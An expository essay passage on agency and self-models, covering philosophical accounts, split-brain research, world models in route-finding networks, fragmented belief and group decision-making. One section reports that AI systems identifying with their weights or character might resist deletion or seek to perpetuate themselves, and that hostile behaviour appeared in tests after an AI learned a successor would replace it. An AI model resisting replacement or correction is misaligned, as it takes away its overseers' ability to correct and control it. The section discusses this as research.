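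We could call a program that turns each input into a fixed output adaptive or completely unadaptive, depending on which changes we count. Its behaviour changes whenever the input changes, but it always follows the same rule.

Abel and colleagues describe their argument as purely philosophical and leave a mathematical definition of frames for later. They also call the choices arbitrary, but their examples don't establish that. A train's speed also depends on a frame, but once we have chosen to measure it from the platform, we can't choose the speed. Once we have said what the thermostat is and which temperatures count as success, whether it regulates the room is a matter of fact.

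Some frames may also be better than others. On the 2009 account, a cell marks its own boundary by rebuilding itself. We could draw a larger boundary around the cell and the sugar next to it, but the cell's processes do not rebuild the sugar. Abel and colleagues leave open how to choose a frame, though they mention predictive and explanatory power as one possible guide. Their argument is strongest against the view that we can tell whether a system is an agent without saying what we are looking for.

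### Grounding agency in the system's own dynamics

Horibe and Suzuki try to separate what a system does from what an observer says about it. They describe a loop between two levels. Let X be a system's detailed state, such as the positions of all its molecules, and V a much simpler summary of X that the system itself produces. The summary in turn limits how the details can change. In a swimming bacterium, for example, the level of a signalling molecule called CheY-P summarises a great deal of chemistry and controls how the tails turn. The system also has a rule F that takes the present summary to an anticipated one:

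V(anticipated) = F(V(now))

On this account, the internal gap is the difference between the anticipated summary and the one that follows. It works as an error signal that the system can use to correct its behaviour, as when bacteria that normally swim towards sugar swim away because it has become concentrated enough to harm them. A system whose corrections fail can still be an agent, such as a person with an anxiety disorder who keeps expecting threats that don't come.

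Horibe and Suzuki apply their criteria to a range of systems:

| System | Does it summarise its own details? | Does the summary steer it? | Agent? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rolling stone | No | Not applicable | No |
| Neural network that only compresses data | Yes | No | No |
| Watt governor | No | Yes | No |
| Simple robot with sensors wired straight to its motors | No | No | No |
| Large language model | Yes | Yes | No |
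| Bacterium | Yes | Yes | Yes, minimally |
| Human being | Yes | Yes | Yes, maximally |

A language model has the whole loop but isn't an agent. Horibe and Suzuki explain this by where its dynamics come from. Developers trained it to meet an objective they chose, whereas a bacterium's dynamics reorganise to keep its own metabolism going.

This conflates two differences, whether a system maintains itself and whether it was designed. If scientists built a cell that matched a bacterium molecule for molecule, it would maintain itself exactly as the bacterium does, even though its designers had chosen every part. If the built cell is an agent, then self-maintenance matters and design does not. Otherwise, agency depends on history, and we could not establish it by studying how a system works now.

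Horibe and Suzuki also use an "external gap" between the system's own dynamics and an observer's model of them. It is hard to see what this adds. A bacterium surely doesn't become less of an agent when microbiologists improve their models, and Horibe and Suzuki themselves say that even a perfect match would not remove the difference in organisation. They also acknowledge that their proposed measures for detecting the loop are still applied from outside.

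Ohmura, Carr and Kuniyoshi (2026), in *A Mathematical Formalization of Self-Determining Agency*, put the important boundary inside the system. In their model, the body and its environment together form a lower level, which changes continuously. The agent's own law operates at a higher level, where it switches between discrete goals. Each goal is a relation that the lower level should satisfy. In simplified form:

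x′ = p(x, e)  
c′ = P(c, w)

Here x is the state of the lower level, c is the current relation, e is the error, or how far x is from satisfying c, and w is whatever else influences the choice of relation. When P changes c, it changes nothing at the lower level directly. But it does change the error, and feedback then moves x until the new relation holds. For Ohmura and colleagues, the law P is the "I" that starts an action. An observer who knew only the lower level's law could not predict what the system would do.

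For example, a heating program might keep the bedroom as warm as the hall during the day and as warm as the kitchen at night. The timer switches the relation, and the heaters work to satisfy it. This seems to fit both equations, but few people would call the timer an "I". The timer is also a physical device, so we could include its state in x and describe everything with a single law. Whether there are two levels then depends on which variables we put where, which is the kind of choice Abel and colleagues have in mind.

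Ohmura and colleagues say their model meets the 2009 conditions, but admit that it is not yet clear how a system could determine meaningful goals for itself. They also set aside the question of how a system produces its own boundary with the environment. Their proposal might explain what starts an action, but the law P could start actions that do not help the system survive.

### Levin's range of events

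In *The Computational Boundary of a "Self"* (2019), the biologist Michael Levin proposes defining a self by a boundary that encloses the events it can measure, model and try to affect. These events can be far away in space or time. A bacterium responds to nearby sugar over a few seconds, a dog can look for something it buried in the next field, and a person can work to protect a forest that will outlive them. A distant star is outside an astronomer's self in this sense, because the astronomer can measure it but cannot affect it.

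Levin uses this to explain how small selves can combine into larger ones. Cells in a tissue exchange electrical and chemical signals, so each one responds to conditions well beyond its membrane, and together they can build or repair an organ. When a cell stops exchanging these signals, it may go back to responding only to its immediate surroundings. Levin suggests that this is part of what happens in cancer. Horibe and Suzuki cite his work on electrical patterns in tissue as an example of a large-scale pattern constraining what individual cells do.

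Levin's boundary can grow or shrink while the skin or membrane stays where it is, which suits systems that plan ahead. But we can't tell whom the model serves from how much the system can measure and affect. A program that controls the heating of an entire city measures and affects far more than a bacterium does, but people choose its target temperatures.

### A small network that detects its own effects

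Before a system can use a model to protect itself, it needs some way to tell itself apart from its surroundings. Ye (2026), in *From Prediction to Self*, studied how this could develop in a very small neural network, with 192 units and fewer than 100,000 parameters. In the basic set-up, the network receives four wavy signals with some noise and predicts their next values. It can also act, and its action changes the first signal:

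signal 1 = its usual value + 2 × action

The network cannot control the other three signals. Ye added parts one at a time and tested whether the network distinguished changes it had caused from changes in the world. For comparison, Ye replaced the network's actions with random noise that had the same average, spread and smoothness but did not depend on the network's state.

| Test | Result | Comparison |
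|---|---|---|
| Prediction accuracy regained after Ye disconnected the action | 74.8% of the earlier level | 57.2% with matched noise |
| Accuracy at encoding "acting now" after Ye removed the training signal for it | 94.9% | 53.9% with matched noise |
| Share of "just acted" moments that a simple reader could detect in the network's state | 56.5% with a record of recent actions | 12.3% without it |

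For the second test, Ye first trained both networks to encode whether they were acting, and they reached 95.3 and 91.9 percent. Ye then removed the training signal, froze all the parameters and ran the networks for 5,000 more steps. Only the network whose own state produced its actions kept the encoding. Ye concludes that a self-representation persists only when it helps the system predict.

The result is suggestive, but the network's parameters were frozen during those 5,000 steps, so any effect of the encoding's usefulness must have shaped the network earlier. The comparison network may also have relied on constant small corrections during training and lost accuracy when these stopped. Ye's tables also report a single representative run, except for one comparison of ways to choose actions, which used five runs.

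The third test reveals what Ye calls the encoding gap. The network could allow for its actions when predicting, but 50 steps or less after it stopped acting, its state contained almost no readable sign that it had acted. Making the action stronger raised detection by only 1.9 percentage points, and a more complex reader did worse than the simple one. The change that worked was an extra input, τ, that keeps a fading record of recent actions:

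τ(now) = 0.95 × τ(before) + 0.05 × |action|

It isn't surprising that the network's state carries more information about recent actions when the experimenter feeds that information in. The more interesting finding is that the network did not need this record in order to use its actions for prediction. Ye compared two predictors, one of which received the current action, and called the difference in their errors the agency gain:

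agency gain = error without the action − error with it

Knowing the action removed 80.7 percent of the error when the network had the record and 81.1 percent when it didn't. A system can therefore use information about its own actions well without having an easily readable self-representation.

The order of training also mattered. Results were best when the network first learned to predict under random actions and only later learned to choose its own. Ye then detected 66.3 percent of the "just acted" moments, compared with 21.5 to 60.5 percent when the network learned both at once. Ye lists four conditions that were jointly sufficient: a state that never resets, actions that affect the input, a record of those actions, and learning to perceive before learning to act. The last was not strictly necessary, since one network that learned everything at once also passed, though narrowly.

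Ye defines agency as the capacity to influence one's own observations, and the network has this capacity. But the experimenter decided which signal it could affect, and the network would keep running no matter how badly it predicted. It has a rudimentary self-model, but the model does not help maintain a boundary of the network's own.

### Knowledge, plans and actions in different systems

It is harder to say whose boundary a model serves when the model, the plan and the action belong to different systems. For example, a hospital patient in a coma may have left written instructions that supply the goal. A diagnostic program has the best information about the patient's body, a doctor uses it to plan the treatment, and nurses carry out the plan. The program's model helps keep the patient alive, though the patient neither has nor uses it.

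People often divide agency this way. A navigation app plans the route, but the driver chooses the destination and drives. A company's directors plan on behalf of a legal entity that can't think, and its employees do the work. Developers can split a language-model agent the same way, keeping the goal in a text file and leaving the planning to the model.

In such an arrangement, a detailed model of a system can be in one place while the aims and actions that make it matter are in another. The diagnostic program could describe the patient's heart accurately without having any aims. The planner could also have aims of its own. If a doctor prefers treatments that pay well, for example, the same model would serve the doctor as well as the patient. If we count all the parts as one larger agent, we have to explain why it includes the nurses but not the company that makes the drugs.

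### What an AI's self-model could cover

A human being has one body and one continuous stream of memories, which makes it fairly obvious what a human self-model should be a model of. *The Artificial Self* argues that AI systems have several reasonable options. When an AI built on a language model refers to itself, it could mean:

- the weights, which are the numbers that training produced;
- a character, or the pattern of behaviour that people recognise across conversations;
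- a single conversation;
- the model together with its tools, instructions and memory;
- a lineage of successive models;
- all the copies that are running at the same time.

The choice affects what self-preservation would involve. An AI that identifies with its weights might try to stop anyone from changing or deleting them. One that identifies with a character might try to get its conversations into the next model's training data, so that the character continues. One that identifies with a whole lineage might see a newer model taking over as a normal stage of life. *The Artificial Self* notes that some of the most dramatic hostile behaviour in tests came after an AI learned that a successor would replace its weights. It also reports that telling an AI to adopt another of these identities can change its behaviour as much as giving it a different goal.

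*Models differ in identity propensities* reports experiments in which 13 models received a description of who they were, then rated a switch to other descriptions. Models given any of the six identities above preferred to keep it in 75 to 96 percent of trials. Models described only as an AI assistant with a certain name preferred to switch 84 percent of the time. Starting from that description, 11 of the 13 liked the character identity best.

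A related experiment tested whether the content of an identity description affected how 15 models rated it on a scale from −2 to +2. Descriptions based on weights and on character scored almost the same, at +0.59 and +0.58, and rewording the weights description hardly changed its score. A description that contradicted itself scored −1.72. This suggests that the models were responding to what the descriptions meant. But the ratings are only answers to a question, and companies train their models in how to talk about themselves, so the ratings don't show that a model would act to preserve the identity it prefers.

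A model's preference for an identity also doesn't show that the identity is coherent. *Incoherent AI identities can also be stable* extends these experiments and finds that models can keep preferring a self-contradictory identity even when offered a coherent one. Earlier models often failed to notice the contradictions, but GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 also showed a weaker form of the effect.

An AI's view of its own extent would not settle how many selves there are either. *Functional Selves and AI Welfare* (2026) argues that two systems could have the same functional self and still be separate candidates for moral concern. The AI in each of two conversations might describe the same character as "me", and one conversation could end while the other continued.

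For now, companies and users maintain most of these boundaries. A company stores the weights and decides which character to train. A user can often rewind a conversation to an earlier point, which leaves the AI with no record of what came after. An AI could have an accurate model of itself as a single conversation and still have no way to keep that conversation open.

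## Fragmented models

A system with a fragmented self-model has several unreconciled models of itself. We can't use these models to predict an action unless we also know which one guides that action.

### A robot with two widths

Suppose a delivery robot has two arms that it can fold against its sides or hold out to carry a tray. It is 60 centimetres wide with its arms folded and 80 with its arms out. The navigation module, which plans routes, stores the width as 60. The collision module, which stops the robot before it hits anything, stores it as 80. Neither module keeps any record of where the arms are. The robot comes to a doorway 70 centimetres wide:

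1. From two metres away, the navigation module compares 60 with 70, plans a route through the doorway and drives forward.
2. At half a metre, the collision module compares 80 with 70, stops the motors and backs the robot away.
3. At one metre, the doorway no longer counts as an immediate hazard, so the collision module releases the motors.
4. The navigation module still has 60 stored, so it plans the same route and drives forward again.

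This can go on until the battery runs out. The robot never touches the door frame, so neither module receives evidence that its number is wrong. The robot also moves the same way whether its arms are folded, when it would fit through, or extended, when it would hit the frame.

Both modules use their models. If we changed the navigation module's width to 75 centimetres, the robot would look for another route, and if we changed the collision module's width to 65, it would drive through. Both modules also serve the same task of getting through without a crash. They differ only in the width they store, and this matters only for doorways between 60 and 80 centimetres wide, where the robot gets stuck. It turns away from narrower doorways and drives through wider ones.

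We could stop the oscillation by copying one number into both modules, but with 60 in both, the robot would hit the frame whenever its arms were out, and with 80 in both, it would never use the doorway. Letting the collision module overrule the navigation module for good would leave the robot parked in front of a doorway it might fit through. A better repair is a shared variable p for the robot's posture, which both modules read before they look up the width w:

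w(p) = 60 if p = folded  
w(p) = 80 if p = out

The two widths no longer contradict each other, because each now applies to a different posture. Both modules allow the robot through only when its arms are folded, and the navigation module can now plan to fold the arms and then go through, which neither module could represent before.

### Fragmented belief

People can have contradictory models too. In 1982, the philosopher David Lewis wrote that he had believed that Nassau Street in Princeton ran roughly east to west, that the railway nearby ran roughly north to south, and that the two were roughly parallel. The three beliefs cannot all be true. Lewis explained that his beliefs were divided into fragments, each consistent, and that different fragments guided him in different situations.

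Contradictory beliefs are awkward for a standard model of belief, an example of what *Fragmentation and the preface paradox* calls the Unified Picture. It represents everything a person believes by one set of possible worlds, B, which contains all the ways things could be if the person's beliefs are right. The person believes a claim P if P is true in every one of those worlds:

B ⊆ P

No possible world makes all three of Lewis's beliefs true, so B would be empty. Since the empty set is a subset of every set, the model would imply that Lewis believes every proposition, including that Princeton is in France. If we replace B with two non-empty sets of worlds, he believes only what is true in every world of at least one set.

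The philosopher Robert Stalnaker used separate belief states to explain why people miss conclusions that follow from what they believe, even when their beliefs are consistent. On his account, someone believes P if at least one of their belief states entails P:

Bᵢ ⊆ P for some i

Suppose a woman believes that her last train leaves at six and that her meeting will end at half past six. If both beliefs belong to the same belief state, she also believes that she will miss the train. If they belong to different states, there may be no single state that entails this. She could then plan her evening around the train and her afternoon around the meeting, and not notice the conflict until somebody asks how she is getting home.

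Elga and Rayo (2019), in *Fragmentation and information access*, add a record of what each piece of information is available for. Their example is Jack, whose neighbour Beatrice Ogden lives in apartment 23-H. When asked how he knows Beatrice Ogden, Jack says at once that she lives in 23-H, but when asked who lives in 23-H, he can't remember. He could deliver a letter addressed to her, but he couldn't greet her by name through the door. His beliefs are consistent and he has the information, but he can retrieve it only when he is given her name.

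Their example of two eyewitnesses shows why a list of beliefs is not enough:

| Task | First witness | Second witness |
|---|---|---|
| Picking the culprit from a lineup | Chooses bearded men | Chooses beardless men |
| Helping a police artist | Describes a beardless man | Describes a bearded man |

We could say of either witness that he or she believes the culprit had a beard and also believes the culprit had none. But the two will do opposite things at the same lineup. To predict what they do, we need a table that pairs each task with the information available for it, which Elga and Rayo call an access table. Elga and Rayo (2021), in *Fragmentation and logical omniscience*, turn such tables into a decision theory. In simplified form, the value of an action a in choice condition c is:

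EU(a, c) = Σ P_c(s) U(a, s)

The sum is over the possible states of the world, s. U measures how much the person wants each result, and P_c gives the probabilities available in condition c. The first witness wants the culprit caught in both conditions, but P_c changes when she moves from the lineup to the artist.

### Too many fragments

If we give every inconsistency its own fragment, the theory can accommodate anything anyone does. Suppose Jack remembers his neighbour's name on Monday and forgets it on Tuesday. We could add a row to his table for Tuesdays, but that would only record what he did. Elga and Rayo accept that a table with very fine rows becomes "a mere listing of overly specific dispositions". They want rows fine enough to capture most of a person's dispositions and coarse enough to describe them systematically, but they offer no rule for finding that balance. They also say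 that the rows need not correspond to separate parts of the mind.

Norby, in *Against fragmentation*, raises a more basic objection. According to the theory, a person acts on a belief when the fragment containing it is active. But if "active" means only that the fragment is guiding what the person does, the theory reduces to the claim that people act on a belief when they act on it. To predict anything, we would have to find out what makes a belief active, such as a recent reminder or a cue in the surroundings. Norby argues that those findings would then explain the behavior without any need for fragments. They also wouldn't match neat fragments, because a picture of an octopus can bring back what someone knows about octopuses but not what they know about spiders, even if both are stored in the same memory system.

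This objection is strong against fragments that we invent after seeing an inconsistency, but weaker where we can identify the fragments some other way. An engineer could read the two widths in the robot's code and predict, before any test, that it would get stuck at 65 centimetres and pass at 85. Some human cases come close to this. Elga and Rayo describe a patient with visual agnosia, a disorder of recognising what one sees, who could not say how a slot was tilted or hold a card at the same angle. Yet when she posted the card through the slot, she turned it correctly as she reached. The division follows the kind of action, so we can predict how she would handle slots and cards she has never seen. The fragments in Lewis's streets example are harder to defend, since we know of them mainly from the mistake they are supposed to explain.

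### Split-brain patients

Surgeons sometimes treat severe epilepsy by cutting the corpus callosum, the largest bundle of fibres between the brain's two hemispheres. The left hemisphere receives the right half of the visual field, controls the right hand and usually produces speech. The right hemisphere receives the left half and controls the left hand. In a classic experiment, a patient sees the word "hot" on the left and "dog" on the right. The patient says "dog" and the left hand draws a fire, but neither response combines the words into "hot dog".

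Split-brain surgery could divide a patient's perception, control of action or self-model. Evidence that one of these is divided does not establish whether the others are, so it is not enough to conclude that the patient has become two agents.

Perception is the clearest case. *Split-Brain* (de Haan, Corballis and colleagues, 2020), a review by researchers from both sides of the present dispute, reports that patients generally cannot say whether two shapes on opposite sides of the visual field match. But the division is incomplete. Patients can judge whether two tilted lines on opposite sides would meet if extended, and can see a dot appear to jump from one side to the other.

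The dispute is about control. In the textbook account, patients can respond to something on the left only with the left hand, and to something on the right only with the right hand or in speech. Pinto and colleagues (2017), in *Split brain*, tested two patients whose corpus callosum was completely cut. Neither could compare pictures across the two halves of the visual field. But both could report that something had appeared anywhere in the field, and could locate and identify it well above chance, whether they responded with either hand or in speech. Pinto and colleagues concluded that the operation had divided perception without creating two conscious agents.

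Volz and Gazzaniga (2018) reply that the hemispheres may be cueing each other. The hemisphere that saw the picture could slightly move the eyes or face, which could tell the other hemisphere which of a few possible answers is right. In an older example of such cueing, experimenters flashed a digit to a patient's right hemisphere, and the patient guessed numbers aloud while his left hand pointed up or down until the guess was correct. De Haan and colleagues note that he may already have known the answer and used the game to help him say it. Volz and Gazzaniga also consider two other routes: deeper brain connections that surgeons leave intact, and the partial control that each hemisphere has over the arm on its own side.

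More recent patients fit the textbook account better. *No disconnection syndrome after near-complete callosotomy* (Bekir, Hopf and colleagues, 2025) describes tests of four people in Germany. In one task, an experimenter touched a blindfolded patient's finger, and the patient then indicated the same place on either the same hand or the opposite one.

| Patient | Corpus callosum | Correct on the same hand | Correct on the opposite hand |
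|---|---|---|---|
| TJ | Completely cut | 26 of 26 | 4 of 30 |
| NR | Completely cut | 7 of 8 | 3 of 8 |
| LJ | Completely cut | 3 of 4 | 0 of 3 |
| BT | About 1 cm left at the back | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |

TJ's results are hard to explain away, but most of the other tests had only a few trials. NR, for example, named three of five objects placed in his left hand, which Bekir and colleagues count as a failure because the result fell just short of statistical significance. NR also copied block patterns equally well with either hand, perhaps because he had practised similar tasks in rehabilitation.

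BT showed no division on any task, which surprised the researchers because they had expected his remaining strip of fibres to carry only visual information. Bekir and colleagues suggest that his brain reorganised around the strip in the six years after surgery. If so, a narrow connection may be enough to bring two hemispheres into agreement, much as one posture variable is enough for the robot.

Both groups presented their work at a 2026 Cognitive Neuroscience Society conference session, *Network Integrity and Disconnection Syndromes*. Edward de Haan reported that it made no difference which hand patients used or whether they answered aloud, even when they were highly confident of their answers. Michael Miller reported that some of the German patients had taken a version of Pinto's test and showed no sign of unified control. His group tracked their eyes during the test, which matters because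 a glance towards a picture could show it to both hemispheres. The groups may disagree partly because the three German patients with complete cuts were tested 6 to 34 months after surgery, whereas many earlier patients had lived with a divided brain for years and could have learned to coordinate.

Split-brain patients' self-models seem less divided than their perception. Either hemisphere can recognise a photograph of the patient's own face. In *Self-Consciousness and “Split” Brains* on The Brains Blog, the philosopher Elizabeth Schechter points out that the speaking hemisphere says "I" about whatever the body does. A patient surprised by the left hand may ask "Why did I do that?" but doesn't blame somebody else.

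Schechter nevertheless thinks that there are two thinkers, each with its own thoughts about "I". People normally tell themselves apart from others because each person feels and moves a different body. The two hemispheres share a body, so each takes the whole body to be its own, and neither distinguishes itself from the other. She concludes that the two thinkers are one person. On this view, two self-models can represent exactly the same boundary of the self and still be separate models.

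They can still disagree about the state of the body. TJ said she felt nothing in her left hand, but she could use her left thumb to point to exactly where an experimenter had touched it. Information about the touch could guide her thumb but not her speech.

In *Self-Consciousness and 'Split' Brains*, a review of Schechter's book, Godfrey-Smith is partly persuaded that split-brain patients sometimes have two minds. He is impressed by reports of patients whose left hand wrote on the back of the right, apparently to pass on what only the right hemisphere had seen. He also takes seriously the possibility that these patients have one mind in everyday life and two during experiments that give each hemisphere different information. If so, the same brain might be fragmented for some tasks and not for others.

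### Good directions from an incoherent map

We can also look for fragments in a neural network by checking whether it treats the same situation consistently. Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, trained networks on turn-by-turn directions for taxi rides in Manhattan. The networks learned to predict the next turn from the starting point, the destination and the turns so far, without being given a map. One network trained on shortest routes produced the shortest path for 97 percent of new pairs of starting points and destinations.

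Legal turns are weak evidence of a good map, though, because many places allow the same turns. Vafa and colleagues illustrate this with a version of Connect Four in which players keep dropping discs until the board is full. If the board has 1,000 rows, a program that picks one of the seven columns at random makes a legal move in more than 99 percent of positions, even though it has no information about the board.

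They therefore tested whole sequences of turns. Suppose two taxis arrive at the same corner by different routes and are going to the same destination. Every sequence of turns that is legal for one is legal for the other. If W(q) is the set of legal sequences from situation q, and N(r) is the set that the network accepts after route r, then for all routes r₁ and r₂ that lead to q, a network with the right map satisfies:

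N(r₁) = N(r₂) = W(q)

The compression score measures how well a network treats two such routes alike. The distinction scores measure whether it separates routes that lead to different situations. Precision is the share of the distinctions it makes that are real, and recall is the share of real distinctions it detects.

| Result | Trained on shortest routes | Trained on random routes |
|---|---|---|
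| Next turn is legal | Nearly 100% | Nearly 100% |
| Compression | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| Distinction precision | 0.35 | 0.99 |
| Distinction recall | 0.20 | 1.00 |
| Valid rides without detours | 99% | 99% |
| Valid rides when 1% of turns are random detours | 69% | 99% |
| Valid rides when 10% are | 8% | 100% |
| Valid rides when 75% are | 0% | 74% |

Vafa and colleagues also drew the street map implied by the networks' directions. Even for the network trained on random routes, the map contained streets with impossible orientations and flyovers that Manhattan doesn't have. Random errors could not explain this, because adding errors at the same rate to correct directions produced a much better map. The researchers concluded that the networks gave good directions without a coherent map.

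Later work points to a different fault in the network trained on random routes. In *World Modeling in Transformers*, Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026) found an accurate map inside the network. They could read off which of some 4,500 intersections the taxi had reached. To test whether the network used this information, they changed its internal record of the taxi's position to a place beside the destination. For 99.3 percent of the intersections they could test, the network's next turn completed the ride from the new position in at least one trial.

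Most of the network's errors were in locating the taxi. It stores the intersections as overlapping patterns, and on long rides far from the destination, the pattern for the true position gets weaker while the noise grows. The pattern for another intersection can then dominate, and the network picks a turn that is legal there but not where the taxi is. Intersections with the same legal turns have similar patterns, so most of these mix-ups are harmless. One harmful kind, described by Beckmann and colleagues, accounts for a quarter of all illegal turns. Removing the noise in those cases cut the probability of an illegal turn by 80 percent.

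In Ismael's terms, the chart is good but the dot for the ship sometimes jumps. The dot corresponds to the network's rudimentary self-model, its record of where "it" is on the map. Errors in this record can produce low compression scores, as can a fragmented map. Beckmann and colleagues examined 146 pairs of routes that ended at the same corner. The network had placed both taxis correctly in every pair, including the 94 that failed the compression test, and went wrong later, on the difficult rides that followed.

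This doesn't vindicate the networks trained on shortest routes, which did far worse on nearly every test and failed after a few detours. *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement* (2026) reports that a new training method raises compression scores on the shortest-route data. This is useful progress, but given Beckmann and colleagues' results, we would need to examine the improved network's internals to tell whether its map or its tracking of its position got better.

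### Self-models in language-model agents

The parts of a language-model agent's self-model are often in different places. Suppose an agent's instructions say that it cannot send email, but a developer later adds an email tool to its software. When a user asks whether it can send email, the agent follows its instructions and says no. When a user asks it to let a customer know about a delay, it finds the tool and sends a message. Describing this agent, like describing Elga and Rayo's witness, would require a table with one row for answering questions and another for carrying out tasks.

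*Agentic Cognitive Depth* rates the self-models of current language-model agents as "fragmentary", with confidence estimates that cover only a single step. It notes that an agent's world model is usually spread across prompts, the language model's weights, stored documents, tools and control software. The rating is a judgement based on other people's research, including MIRROR, a benchmark of sixteen models from eight laboratories. In that benchmark, models' predictions about their own performance often failed to carry over to other subjects, combine across tasks or change after feedback.

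Models also had signals about their own reliability that they did not use when choosing what to do, which is a different fault from fragmentation. For example, a coding agent may accurately estimate that it is bad at a task but ignore the estimate, in which case it has a self-model it does not use. If that estimate makes it cautious when answering questions but it chooses tasks using an inflated estimate, it has two conflicting self-models.

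The proposed remedy is a registry of the agent's capabilities, kept outside the language model, which the rest of the system can consult and update. The registry would do for the email agent what the posture variable does for the robot, provided that the agent's answers and actions both depend on it. *Agentic Cognitive Depth* predicts that agents with explicit models of this kind will behave more reliably, but leaves the experiments to future work.

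### When separate models can work

Having more than one model is often harmless, and sometimes useful. To turn a bicycle right, a rider usually starts by steering left. Most cyclists do this correctly but, according to Elga and Rayo, would describe the opposite if asked how to turn. The false description seldom interferes with riding because it guides only what they say, though it would matter if they had to program a robot to ride.

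The route-finding network shows how separate parts can contribute to the same action. Beckmann and colleagues found that one mechanism favours turns that are legal at the current intersection, while another, the "goal compass", favours turns towards the destination. When they disabled the compass, the network still made legal turns but rarely reached distant destinations. The network adds the two mechanisms' scores for each possible turn and chooses from the totals, so neither mechanism needs the other's information.

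The two-width robot has no such meeting point. Its modules take turns controlling the motors, each undoing what the other did, and the robot keeps no record of the retreat that could change its next plan. It therefore fails to act as one agent at doorways between 60 and 80 centimetres wide, even though each module works properly. The witness's two descriptions of the culprit can damage a police investigation just as much, but they don't stop her from acting, because she never has to pick from a lineup and help the artist at the same time.

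Keeping models apart can even be useful. Egan (2008), in *Seeing and believing*, questions the assumption that we would be more rational without fragmentation. As Elga and Rayo describe his suggestion, fragmentation may be practically indispensable for creatures like us, who form beliefs immediately from senses that are sometimes wrong. Plausibly, it can keep a mistaken glance from overturning everything else a person believes.

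A robot designer faces the same trade-off. If both modules read one posture sensor and it sticks at "folded", both will use a width of 60 centimetres and the robot will drive its outstretched arms into the door frame. A collision module with its own fixed width of 80 centimetres would prevent the crash. The designer could keep that independent check and have each retreat trigger a message to the navigation module, which would then fold the arms, confirm their position with a second sensor and switch the collision module to the smaller width. The robot would no longer be stuck at the door, even though its models would still be separate.

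## When parts share a self-model but do not act as one

The two-width robot got stuck because its parts had different models. Parts can also work against each other when they all have the same correct model.

Suppose a furniture company gives every manager the same accurate chart of who runs each division, who can overrule whom, and what earns each manager a bonus. Sales managers earn theirs by taking orders, the factory manager by keeping down the cost of each chair, and the warehouse manager by holding little stock. So the sales team promises any colour within two weeks, but the factory makes only one colour a month because long runs are cheaper. The warehouse refuses to store enough chairs in the other colours to fill orders on time, so many customers cancel.

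The managers all have an accurate chart of the company, and they use it to fight each other. The sales team knows that only the managing director can interrupt a production run, so they phone her whenever a big customer complains. The factory manager knows it too, so he starts his longest runs when she is on holiday. These tactics depend on the managers' shared model of the company, and would stop working if everyone were given the chart of a different company. A more detailed chart of their own company would only make them better at fighting each other.

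### Consistent members, inconsistent group

The owner could scrap the bonuses and pay everyone a share of the profits. The managers would then have one aim, but they would still need a way to combine their judgements. Suppose three directors have to decide whether to build a second factory. They agree that it will pay only if demand keeps rising (p) and the company can borrow cheaply (q).

| | p | q | p and q |
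|---|---|---|---|
| First director | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Second director | Yes | No | No |
| Third director | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each director is consistent, but the majority accepts p, accepts q and rejects "p and q". This is the discursive dilemma, which is central to philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit's theory of group agency. If the company acted on all three results, it would hire salespeople to meet rising demand and take out a cheap loan, then refuse to build the factory. The minutes of the meeting would be an accurate self-model, but the judgments they recorded would contradict each other.

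Changing the size of the majority doesn't help. Suppose the directors want a rule that gives each of them equal weight, treats every proposition alike, and settles each proposition based only on their opinions about it. Only the number of supporters can matter under such a rule. In the example, p, q and "not both" each have two supporters. If two are enough, the company accepts all three, which is inconsistent. If two are not enough, it rejects all three, so it denies p but accepts "p and q". List and Pettit proved in 2002 that no rule of this kind can guarantee complete and consistent judgements for every combination of consistent opinions.

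A group that wants to act on a consistent set of judgements therefore has to add something to its procedure, and give something up:

| Procedure | Decision | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Vote on p and q, then work out the conclusion | Build | Two of the three directors think the factory won't pay |
| Vote only on the conclusion | Don't build | The company has no view on demand or borrowing to use next time |
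| Vote in sequence and never contradict an earlier result | Depends on the order | Whoever sets the agenda can choose the outcome |
| Follow the first director | Build | The other two have no say |

The order of the votes matters. If the directors vote on p and then on "p and q", they accept the first and reject the second. The company must then reject q, although two directors believe it.

List and Pettit argue in *Group Agency and Supervenience* that a rational group's judgement on a proposition has to depend on its members' whole sets of judgements, not just on their judgements on that proposition. Voting on the premises works this way. In the example, only one of the three directors accepts "p and q", but the company accepts it. If the other two had rejected both p and q, one director would still accept "p and q", but the company would reject it. In both cases, the directors' opinions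 and the procedure together fix the result.

The loss of responsiveness also gives directors a reason to misreport what they think. The second director believes demand will rise but doesn't want the factory. By voting against p, he can defeat it two to one and stop the project. The procedure gives the company a coherent view only if its directors are willing to lose some decisions that a majority of them would have won.

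List and Pettit conclude that groups with suitable procedures really are agents. Moen (2023), in *Groups as fictional agents*, questions whether they are, and Alexander and Morley (2021), in *Accounting for groups*, argue that List and Pettit's formal conditions do not naturally describe how real groups deliberate. The dilemma remains despite both objections, because a board that votes proposition by proposition will sometimes contradict itself whether or not we call the company an agent.

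### Having to act with one body

The philosopher Derek Parfit argued that no deep fact makes someone the same person from one year to the next. Korsgaard, in *Personal Identity and the Unity of Agency* (1989), replies that even if he is right, we have practical reasons to regard ourselves as single agents.

One of Korsgaard's reasons for treating a person as a single agent is that she has only one body. If the two halves of your brain disagree about what to do and each sends its own orders to your limbs, neither half will get anything done until they settle the matter. Korsgaard's other reason concerns the standpoint from which we choose. Someone deciding between two desires chooses on a principle she regards as her own, rather than waiting to see which desire is stronger. Choosing this way unifies her, whatever is going on in her brain.

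Korsgaard extends this to unity over time. Careers and friendships take years, so anyone who pursues them has to think of her future self as the same person carrying out the same plans. Korsgaard writes, "You are one continuing person because you have one life to lead." The philosopher Thomas Nagel imagined a society that copies everyone over thirty into new matter once a year. Korsgaard counts even a member of this society as one person over time, because that person could still carry out long projects.

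The same reasoning allows for agents of different sizes. Parfit compared a person to a nation, which is nothing more than its citizens living together in certain ways. Korsgaard compares a person to a state instead. People who share a territory need a way to settle conflicts and make plans together, and they become a state when they adopt one for that reason. The parts of a person need one even more, since they can't move apart.

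But a system can need unity without having it. The two-width robot had one set of wheels and kept driving back and forth. Korsgaard could answer that the robot doesn't deliberate, so it never takes up the standpoint from which it would have to unify itself. *Practical Reason and the Unity of Agency*, a review of her later book *Self-Constitution* (2009), raises the harder objection that unity may just be a good quality for an agent to have, rather than a requirement for being one. Agents could then be unified or disunified, just as they can be clever or stupid.

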